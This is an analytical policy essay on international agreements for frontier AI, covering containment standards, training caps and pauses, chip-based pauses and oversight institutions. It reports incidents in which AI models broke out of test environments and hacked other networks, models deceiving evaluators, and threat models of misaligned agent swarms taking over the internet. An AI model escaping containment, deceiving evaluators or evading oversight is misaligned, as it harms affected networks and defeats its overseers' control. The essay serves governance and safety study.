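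It would also discourage companies from searching their records carefully, because those that do would look more dangerous than those that don't. Aviation has a partial remedy. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the regulator generally waives the penalty if they report promptly. An AI registry could offer similar protection to developers that report quickly and withhold it from those that conceal a failure.

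### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. According to CNA, he has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks from AI.

The Anthropic and Meta cases fit his description well, because in both someone mistakenly left a test environment connected. Anthropic found no evidence of any model "pursuing a goal of its own", as quoted in Tech.co's *AI Models Are Breaking Free*. The signatories themselves call some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*.

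But technical standards exist to prevent engineering failures. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state soon adopted rules for building boilers, and American mechanical engineers published a national code a decade later. Neither the state nor the engineers had to believe that boilers threatened humanity. If LeCun is right, containment standards should be cheap and effective, because developers already know how to do most of what the standards would require.

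His view is a better argument against going further. If carelessness is the whole problem, the incidents are no reason to stop training larger models, and domestic rules might be enough. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the AI Act is enough to deal with rogue AI systems. But the Act may not cover a model that nobody sells in Europe, and a careless test of such a model in California or Hangzhou could still harm Europeans.

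The OpenAI incident fits LeCun's view less well, because the models got through a barrier that OpenAI had built. The Center for AI Safety regards this as evidence of misalignment, since the models pursued their task in a way nobody wanted. It also expects that making computer security strong enough for robust containment will take years, while capabilities advance much faster. If so, a barrier that contains this year's model may not contain next year's, and a fixed standard would soon be useless. A few incidents cannot settle this disagreement, but the parties could agree to retest their barriers with each more capable model. This would waste little effort even if LeCun is right, and it would be essential if he is wrong.

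### What a shared standard could contain

The most familiar containment rules are those for biological laboratories. The American manual on laboratory safety defines four biosafety levels. At level 1, scientists work at an open bench with microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the one that causes tuberculosis, so air must flow into the laboratory and not out of it. At level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, staff wear suits with their own air supply or handle the viruses inside sealed cabinets.

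These levels come with outside checks for the most dangerous work. American laboratories that hold certain microbes and toxins must register with the federal government, accept inspections and immediately report any theft, loss or release. Smallpox provides a small international precedent, since the World Health Organization inspects safety at the two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, that hold the last known stocks of the virus.

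Scientists usually know how dangerous a microbe is before they order it, whereas an AI developer learns what a model can do by testing it, and the model may escape during the test. A developer should therefore place a new model in the highest containment class it might plausibly need, and relax the precautions only after seeing the test results.

The best-known scale for weight security comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels according to which attackers each level should usually stop.

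| RAND level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and company insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

In their talk *The AI Security Landscape*, Lahav and Nevo stress that a state that steals a model can also get around its safety measures. When the RAND report they co-wrote came out, the team thought SL5 was not yet achievable.

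Biosafety levels mostly prescribe measures, while RAND's levels prescribe a result. Measures are easier to check, because an inspector can see whether a cable is there, but a laboratory can have every required measure and still be insecure. The parties could test results by hiring skilled attackers to try to break in, though a failed attempt wouldn't prove that other attackers would fail. A good standard would include both measures and results. The table shows what such a standard might look like for models with hacking ability, and treats the three kinds of containment separately.

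| Class | What the model can do in tests | Isolation during testing | Weight security | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little more than existing tools | Ordinary company network | SL2 | Any, including open weights |
| 2 | Break into weakly defended networks with some human help | No internet by default; a short list of approved sites if needed, with live monitoring | SL3 | Through the developer's own servers |
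| 3 | Break into well-defended networks alone | Physically separate network; two people approve every transfer | SL4 or higher | Vetted users only |

The letter's recommendations would need a similar scale, because they do not specify how much hacking ability makes a model "cyber-capable". Most frontier models can find some software weaknesses. If the term covered all of them, a default air gap for organisations that deploy models would rule out nearly every online AI service.

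An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have federal agencies set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and publish them within six months. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, much as the Pentagon stations staff in its contractors' factories. The United States and China could agree on the levels and each use its own examiners, but they would need a way to confirm each other's results.

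Evaluators need protection from the companies they evaluate. The Center for AI Safety cites an article by Gabriel Weil showing that private organisations have a reason to grade leniently when developers pay them. Tamindir relays a Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to limit how outside evaluators could use the information they gathered, weeks after the companies joined a voluntary programme that let evaluators into their laboratories. Some limits are reasonable because evaluators see trade secrets, but a standard should void any contract term that stops them from reporting a containment failure.

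### Existing rules in the United States and China

American companies have written several parts of such a standard for themselves. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, borrowed the idea of biosafety levels, requiring stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to RAND's security levels for protecting model weights. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. But each company judges for itself when its model has reached a level, and it can rewrite its policy. The outside auditor promised in the White House Accord could check some of this work, but only for companies that cooperate.

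China has a single national document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from the cybersecurity standards committee TC260. Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the framework's listed risks include models breaking out of test environments, deceiving their evaluators and improving themselves. TC260 also published a practice guide on the secure use of AI agents in July 2026, and on September 18 it opened a consultation on a second guide, about developing them. None of the three documents is a mandatory standard.

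Both countries have identified the danger, but neither has a binding rule specifically aimed at it. They differ on who can inspect a laboratory. Chinese regulators have inspection powers, but independent evaluators have no continuing role during development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed giving them such a role in American laboratories, with the same access as an employee. Beijing may be wary of adopting his idea because the same essay called for blocking chip sales to China. Comparing the two countries' technical guides would be a less contentious place to start. Chinese officials have an obvious interest in doing so, since the country's cyberspace regulator warned on September 1 about frontier models bypassing their test environments.

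### Hard cases

An air gap would make many agents useless because they need the internet to do their work. An agent that books travel has to see live prices, and one that repairs software has to fetch the latest version. The British institute gave its agents internet access because real attackers have it and the institute wanted a realistic test. After its incident, the institute tightened access controls, began monitoring evaluations as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them.

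A standard could require developers to show that the task needs each connection. The software agent can often work offline from a stored copy of the files it needs. The travel agent can have access to a few booking sites, but should need a person's approval before it pays. Neither needs permission to scan other people's networks. These limits will sometimes fail, because an approved website may have a weakness that the model can exploit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists secure infrastructure for evaluations as a research priority, so experts do not regard the problem as solved. For class 3 models, the safest rule for now is probably to keep the air gap during testing and accept less realistic results.

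An open-weight model can become dangerous after its release. Suppose a Chinese company tests a model in March, finds that it belongs in class 1 and publishes the weights. In June someone gives it better tools and further training, and it reaches class 2. By then thousands of people may have copies. A bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" their systems, but no developer can do that to a copy on someone else's computer.

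Most of the agreement's safeguards therefore have to apply before a model is published. Developers could test the model with the tools and extra training that outsiders are likely to add, then offer it only through their own servers for a few months, while they can still withdraw it. If the model reaches a higher class anyway, the company's government should warn others and help them repair the weaknesses it can exploit. Reaching a higher class should not count as a violation if the company tested the model honestly, because governments would otherwise have a reason to ignore bad news about their own models.

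Such a rule would meet resistance in both countries. In China, Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, would not welcome a delay. Kimi K3 has open weights and, according to Information Age, benchmark scores comparable to those of the industry leaders. In the United States, more than 50 companies signed a letter in July calling open-weight models essential to American leadership in AI. The companies did allow for "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems", which leaves some room for a rule that applies only to the most capable models.

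A state might exempt its military laboratories from containment rules. In *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (2026), Richards and Arrington observe that governments now view advanced AI as a strategic national asset. Armed forces will want models that can attack networks, and they will not promise to keep such models offline forever. But a state that intends to use such a model still doesn't want it to cause damage by accident while it is being developed. The agreement could require isolation during development and testing, in both military and civilian laboratories, and leave deliberate use to other rules.

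The history of biological weapons shows the danger of an exemption. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning biological weapons, but the treaty had no inspectors. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

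Foreign examiners are unlikely to be allowed into a military AI laboratory either. A state could instead use military examiners from outside the laboratory's chain of command, and be required to report to other states only when a containment failure affects someone outside its own networks. Rival states would have to take most of this on trust. It would still be better than a full exemption, which companies could exploit by taking defence contracts, as they could an exemption from giving notice of training runs.

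## Agreements to limit or pause development

Under a containment standard, a company may train any model as long as it keeps the model behind good enough barriers. Some researchers doubt that any barrier will hold a much more capable model, so they want states to restrict the training itself.

### Five kinds of limit

News reports often call every such restriction a "pause", but the proposals forbid quite different things.

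| Limit | What it forbids | What it still allows | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red line | A particular capability or use, such as a model that copies itself to outside servers | All other development | Usually nothing |
| Cap on training | Runs above a set amount of computation | Smaller runs, and use of existing models | A decision to raise or remove the cap |
| Conditional pause | Further development of a model that fails an agreed test | Development of models that pass | Proof that the developer has reduced the risk |
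| Slower agreed pace | Progress faster than an agreed schedule | Progress within the schedule | An agreed date, or better safeguards |
| Indefinite halt | All training that advances the frontier | Use of existing models, and systems for narrow tasks | Conditions set in advance, with no date |

A limit on AI capabilities works only if the parties can tell when someone has exceeded it. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). There is no accepted way to measure this, so governments could not yet apply such a limit.

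Under a conditional pause, the parties must decide who stops when a model fails a safety test. If only its developer stops, rivals overtake it, so every company will lobby for easy tests. If everyone stops, the country that is behind must halt because of the leader's model, even though its own models are still harmless.

An agreement to slow the growth of training computation can delay AI progress by less than it seems to, because training methods also improve. Frontier training computation has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate it takes 2.9 years to grow a hundredfold. If states held growth to twofold a year, it would take 6.6 years, a delay of almost four years. But if training methods also became three times as efficient every year, effective computation would grow fifteenfold a year without the agreement and sixfold with it. A hundredfold gain would then take 1.7 years without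 the agreement and 2.6 years with it, a delay of about ten months.

### Early calls for a ban

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts asked all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading laboratory did so (Nautilus, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*).

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, one of two later statements that called for lasting prohibitions. It urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. It left the choice of red lines to governments but suggested some, such as a ban on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Governments have reached no such agreement.

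The following month the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with extreme risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely. The statement had over 50,000 signatories when the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. It did not explain how governments could enforce a ban, and Scher and colleagues at MIRI present their draft agreement as a way to do so.

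### What the MIRI draft would do

The draft is meant to stop developers from building superintelligence until they can do so safely. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, which other powerful states could later join. The paper estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two countries paused, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition therefore has to bring in nearly every other country. It would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure, and could impose sanctions on states that refused to join.

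At Heim and Koessler's price for computation, a training run at the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000, and a run at the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP costs about $7,000. The rules would therefore apply to university departments and small companies. Inspectors would also check that approved runs used only known methods, perhaps from an official list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

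Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation, they would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for needing approval, but five years to reach 10^24, the threshold for prohibition. The owner of a small cluster could therefore easily do a run that needed approval without seeking it, but could hardly do a prohibited one without combining several clusters. Inside monitored facilities, chips could keep running existing models while inspectors checked that nobody was training new ones.

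The coalition would also forbid research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes the agreement harder to check. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue. Article IX covers how to verify the research ban. According to the proposal, only an estimated thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, so governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

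These restrictions might last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting them include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and an internationally monitored project to build superintelligence cautiously.

Scher and colleagues would introduce all this in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding more burdensome restrictions as political support grew. Advance notice and incident alerts would fit the early stages. But they warn that delay lets chips spread further and gives governments more time to build secret facilities. If the first stages take too long, it may no longer be possible to verify the last one.

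### The dispute over the low ceiling

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is about one five-hundredth of the computation Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Scher and colleagues give three reasons for setting it so low. First, nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs, and they consider setting the ceiling too high far worse than setting it too low. Second, several models near the frontier in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24, were only slightly above it. Third, methods will probably improve before any agreement takes effect, so a run at the ceiling would then produce a better model than it would today.

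The LessWrong post *AI breakout time* gives another reason to pause early. Existing models help researchers build their successors, so each further step towards dangerous capabilities takes less time than the last. If states pause late, a violator starts close to those capabilities and needs little time to reach them.

The ceiling looks far too strict to anyone who wants to restrict only clearly dangerous work. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that governments should target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. A ban on $700,000 training runs would almost certainly fail that test. It would forbid anyone to train another Llama 3 70B, which has been public since 2024 without causing any known catastrophe. The ban would also be inconsistent, because models trained with hundreds of times more computation would stay in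 use.

The low ceiling provides a safety margin against better training methods. If efficiency triples every year, lowering the ceiling tenfold adds about two years before permitted runs can produce a given capability. If the ban on research worked, efficiency would improve more slowly and the parties could accept a higher ceiling. The ceiling and the research ban, the two strictest parts of the draft, therefore partly substitute for each other.

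The draft may also be too lenient, because it leaves the world's AI chips in place and a country that abandoned the agreement could start a large run quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk. If states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI.

The draft focuses on training because it assumes that states will act before anyone has built a dangerous model. It says that once a model can cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, governments must also control how people run it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restrictions on running models among the powers authorities may need. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about summer 2026, mainly because AI increasingly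 helps build its next generation. If he is right, a ceiling on training alone may already be insufficient.

### A treaty that pauses only dangerous models

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty". A training run above a compute threshold would trigger close oversight rather than a ban. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and risk management. A network of AI safety institutes (government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute) would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

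As Heim and Koessler recommend, the compute threshold is only a first filter, so a large but harmless model could go ahead. But the decision to pause a model then depends on audits, and rival states may disagree about them. Suppose the treaty pauses any model that succeeds in more than 25% of a set of simulated cyberattacks. The American institute gives a model ordinary tools and reports 18%, while the Chinese institute gives it better tools and reports 31%. The parties would need to agree in advance on the tools, the number of attempts and who runs the tests.

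A conditional pause is the better choice if dangerous capabilities appear gradually enough for tests to detect them in time. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when those capabilities will appear, so they would stop development well before that point. The July incidents partly support their caution, since models broke out during tests meant to measure their abilities.

### A pause built into the chips

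In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run finished models.

A chip can be made to run AI models but not train them, because training needs extra operations, such as those that work out how to change each weight. An inference-only chip would restrict these operations. The strictest version would build an approved model's weights into the circuit so that nobody could alter them. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, write that chips with built-in weights already exist but are not very attractive commercially because new models replace old ones so quickly. A pause would remove that drawback.

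Governments would meanwhile find and register the existing training chips, check that nobody used them for training, and phase them out. The phase-out is the main advantage over the MIRI draft, which allows the chips to stay. As the chips disappear, a state that wants to break the agreement needs longer to rebuild its capacity. The English version of the article in Mint also suggests "scientific preserves", where researchers could use some training chips openly under international supervision.

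Fithian told Nautilus that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, which would be hard to disguise as ordinary use. He added that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. But a violator will need fewer chips as methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, about 410 of the same chips could match that run after five years, and two after ten. If it grows 1.6-fold a year, matching the run after ten years would still take about 910.

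Another Astra would not advance the frontier, and a violator who wanted a hundred times more effective computation would need a hundred times as many chips. But if efficiency tripled every year, that would take only 170 chips after ten years. The paper acknowledges that the length of the pause depends on efficiency. Ten years seems plausible only if progress in methods slows sharply, which might happen if researchers lose the large clusters they need to test their ideas at scale.

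The plan would also make it cheaper to run existing models for longer, which improves their results up to a point. A hardwired pause would therefore slow the growth of capabilities but not stop it.

### Proposals to slow down without stopping

Many people in the industry want the ability to slow AI development but do not want to halt it now. On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that governments would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and the number of signatories soon rose to 1,224, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

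The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. The letter appeals to government because a laboratory that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to the prisoner's dilemma. Fortune describes the letter's wording as "slightly vague". This probably helped it attract signatures, because people who disagree about when to slow down can still agree that somebody should develop the means to do so.

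Fist and colleagues accept that governments should prepare but doubt that the benefits of slowing down clearly outweigh the drawbacks. If a slowdown becomes necessary, they would first define the point at which automated research is likely to cause severe risks. Past that point, governments would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

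Amodei's September essay is more specific. He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
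- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also wants to stop China from overtaking the United States and would restrict its access to advanced chips. His plan is therefore mainly for democracies, though he hopes for an agreement with China as well. The MIRI draft and the hardwired pause need China to take part from the start.

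Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed American legislation including speed limits on AI systems building their successors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes one such limit, under which every frontier laboratory would have to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to make future models more capable.

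A fixed wait of 60 to 90 days between generations of models would have the most effect if self-improvement became very fast, which is when governments would most want to slow development. If each generation takes six months to build, the wait lengthens that time by a third to a half. If AI researchers cut the build time to one month, the same wait makes each generation take three to four times as long.

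As a simpler temporary measure, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests making companies use all their computing power to run models for customers until governments have rules under which training can resume.

Anthropic also postponed pre-training of its next flagship model from November until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training starts. This is a fair criticism of any voluntary slowdown, especially one between rival states. To address this, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify.

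### The argument for a pause

The case for a pause depends on three premises: more capable AI systems are more dangerous, more time leads to better safeguards, and states can enforce the pause.

On the first premise, Amodei points to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The reasoning behind this forecast is sound as long as misalignment does not fall. But more capable models could also be better at finding and repairing weaknesses, so the premise has to be that danger grows faster than safeguards. The past year supports this, since several companies took days or months to learn that their models had broken into other organisations.

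The second premise has become more plausible since 2023. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because studying those models to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

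His comparison also suggests that a very long halt would have diminishing returns. Researchers would eventually learn most of what they can from current models, but if superintelligence is as different from these models as humans are from bacteria, much about it would remain unknown. Scher and colleagues would answer that alignment may take decades and that a mistake with superintelligence could be irreversible. They also doubt that AI could do the alignment research quickly, because early systems might be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy for anyone to rely on their solution.

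The third premise is easiest to defend for a short pause, while frontier training still needs enormous clusters. Some proposals would go further and verify detailed rules. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, for example, proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the companies. Eichengreen and colleagues argue that states would also hold back because they deal with each other repeatedly, so a state that cheats may lose more when cooperation ends than it gains at first. This reasoning works for trade disputes but is less reassuring here, because if the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the others, it would have no reason to fear their retaliation.

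The second and third premises are therefore in tension. A pause of a year or two would be easier to maintain but might be too short to make superintelligence safe, while a pause of several decades would leave enough time for research but require states to police ever smaller clusters.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious drawback of a pause is that it would delay AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If a five-year pause delayed treatments that would otherwise prevent 20 million deaths a year, about a third of all deaths, 100 million more people would die. With a world population of 8 billion, the pause would still save lives on balance if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk at 1% should therefore reject the pause, while someone who puts it at 10% should support it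 if it would remove more than an eighth of that risk.

This calculation leaves out future generations and economic gains, and it probably exaggerates the loss, because doctors and scientists could keep using existing models. But it shows why people who agree on the facts about AI can disagree about a pause. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed humans at every task. Such surveys measure opinion, and governments cannot use them to work out how much of the risk a pause would remove.

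Some critics fear a sudden jump in AI capabilities when a pause ends. According to a comment on an AI Impacts blog post, computation may be the bottleneck for AI, and it will keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier training stops. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every 2.1 years and efficiency triples every year, the same budget would buy almost 1,300 times as much effective computation after five years. When the pause ended, a company could make several generations of progress in a single training run.

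A hardwired pause would limit this jump by replacing the training chips, and MIRI's research ban would do so by slowing the improvement in methods, which accounts for most of the 1,300-fold gain. States could also lift a cap gradually and test the models at each step. But once states expected a great advantage from the largest permitted run, each would be under pressure to raise the cap faster.

A halt also gives great power to whoever decides on exceptions. Under the MIRI draft, the American and Chinese governments would control the council, track researchers and monitor large computing facilities. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers. They argue that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence, and they propose shared control, narrow authority and transparency as protections. This argument is persuasive only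 to someone who expects superintelligence soon, because anyone else will see the surveillance as a definite harm and the danger it prevents as speculative.

Companies could benefit too. Eichengreen and colleagues warn that developers of approved models might become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself and notes that Amodei proposed a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race. That timing is a good reason for governments to set the pace and publish every exemption they grant, even if Amodei is right.

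In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports stronger limits and wants Dario Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If Amodei would favour it, his main worry about a pause is China, and better verification could change his mind. If not, he thinks the benefits of continued development are worth the remaining risk, and no inspection system would persuade him.

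The ban on research is the hardest part of the MIRI draft to defend. The draft describes the ban as undesirable but necessary. Steady gains from research would eventually allow ordinary computers to train dangerous models, and a single discovery can save years of work. The Transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate cited in the draft. A new approach that needed far less computation could make the limits on chips useless.

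Governments restrict some nuclear research, but nuclear weapons also require rare materials, while an AI researcher can test many ideas on a few rented chips. Barnett estimates that developers could have found half of the 36 improvements he catalogued with only eight H100s, half of what the draft would let anyone keep unmonitored. Forbidden research is also hard to separate from safety research. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on human preferences, partly to make it safer, and the method later helped turn language models into successful products.

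A narrower rule could leave publication and small experiments unrestricted but forbid new methods in large monitored runs until inspectors approve them. It would miss some discoveries, including any that made small clusters dangerous, but it would control the large runs that many discoveries need before they become useful. Governments would also not have to judge what thousands of scientists were thinking about.

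## The bodies and legal forms proposed

Any international agreement on frontier AI needs institutions to do four jobs: receive notices of training runs and accidents, write standards, inspect laboratories and data centres, and call governments together when a model turns out to be dangerous. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees civilian nuclear technology, does a version of all four. States report nuclear accidents to it, its experts publish safety standards, its inspectors visit nuclear sites, and its board can refer a state that breaks its commitments to the UN Security Council.

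Governments could set up an AI agency on the same pattern. Inspectors who had read the notices would know what to look for, and everyone would use the same definition of a training run. In the coalition described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), for example, a single technical body would receive the code and data for each monitored run and then watch the run.

But if one agency did all these jobs, a dispute over one could stop the others. Russia kept sending notices of missile launches after it stopped implementing New START, probably partly because a separate 1988 agreement covered them. If one agency handled both inspections and alerts, a government that expelled the inspectors might also stop sending accident alerts. The jobs also require different people. An alert office needs a diplomat and an engineer on call at all hours, while a standards committee needs researchers from many laboratories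 and several months for debate.

### An atomic agency for AI

The IAEA is the usual model for a new institution. Völkerrechtsblog, a German blog on international law, argues that AI has exposed the limits of national regulation, as nuclear technology once did. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, consider an international AI agency urgent because AI is too important to leave to a few companies or powerful states. They were responding to OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had proposed a US-led forum of governments and independent experts. They consider his proposal incomplete, though better than leaving every country to improvise.

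The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and farming, and in return they accept inspections to show that they are not diverting material to weapons. An AI agency could offer access to computing power and expertise in the same way, which would attract many members.

The nuclear bargain treats states unequally, however. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, most members must accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which civilian sites the IAEA may inspect, and it has no right to enter their weapons laboratories. An exact copy for AI would require inspections in countries such as Kenya and Norway but not in the United States and China, which have nearly all the frontier developers. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, interviewed by Goldberg in *The Evolution of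 AI Diplomacy at the UN*, recalls that during earlier UN negotiations some developing countries suspected that "safety" was a way to deny them the technology, as with the NPT. She sees more agreement on managing risks now.

A better precedent for inspecting companies is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which visits private chemical plants in both the United States and China under strict rules on confidential business information. But a chemical plant's products have been familiar for decades, while an AI inspector might see a training method that a rival would pay billions for. An AI agency would also have to hire people who can earn far more at the companies they inspect.

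An agency like the IAEA would also take a long time to set up. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957. At Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs would grow about 350-fold in that time.

### Certifying states instead of companies

In 2023 Robert Trager of Oxford University and colleagues proposed a lighter design, an International AI Organization that would certify states. Its assessors would check whether a country had adequate laws for its AI developers and enforced them, while national regulators would deal with the companies. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips. A government would want certification so that its companies could keep their customers.

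Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines. If American officials judge that a country falls short of the organization's standards, they can stop that country's airlines from adding flights to the United States. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, works without a treaty. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks treat those countries with more suspicion.

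This design protects company secrets well, because the assessors read laws and interview regulators and never need to see a model. It would not help in an emergency, since an assessment takes months and a government may need years to correct the faults it finds, as Pakistan did when it spent four years on the money-laundering list.

The United States is the biggest obstacle because it has no federal law on reporting accidents and would fail an honest assessment today. Other members would then have to stop buying goods made with American AI or make an exception for the strongest state. The import ban would also be hard to enforce. A shoe factory in Vietnam could plan its production with an open-weight model from an uncertified country, and a customs officer in Rotterdam would have no way to tell.

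Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr would put pressure on companies directly, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would admit an AI company to their combined markets only if it accepted pre-release testing and independent audits. This seems more practical for now, because OpenAI could meet the conditions even if the United States passed no law. But controlling market access would give these countries little influence over a model that a company uses only internally.

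### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, combines certification with control of chips:

- National rules would require risk assessments, approval in advance, reports on how data centres are used, and a check before release.
- An International AI Agency would monitor these national systems and bring them into line with each other.
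- A Secure Chips Agreement would bar states without a certified system from importing advanced chips.
- The United States and its allies would develop frontier AI together with companies, in a public-private partnership.

The chips agreement gives the agency a stronger sanction than a ban on shoes would, because chips are scarcer, more expensive and easier to trace. The sanction works best against countries that import chips. It gives the agency no leverage over the United States, where the leading chip designer is based, and its leverage over China will weaken as China makes more of its own chips. The partnership might also undermine the agency, because China would be unlikely to trust inspectors from a system whose founders were jointly building the most powerful models.

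Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare three broader regimes, based on non-proliferation, verification, or an international monopoly over the technology. They conclude that it is too soon to tell which is most feasible. The precedent for a monopoly is unpromising, since the United States proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities in 1946 and the Soviet Union refused.

### Networks of institutes and a two-country arrangement

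Some governments already employ people who test frontier models. In November 2024 ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU but not China, launched a network of AI safety institutes to compare their methods. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It could write testing standards sooner than a new agency, because the experts are already in place.

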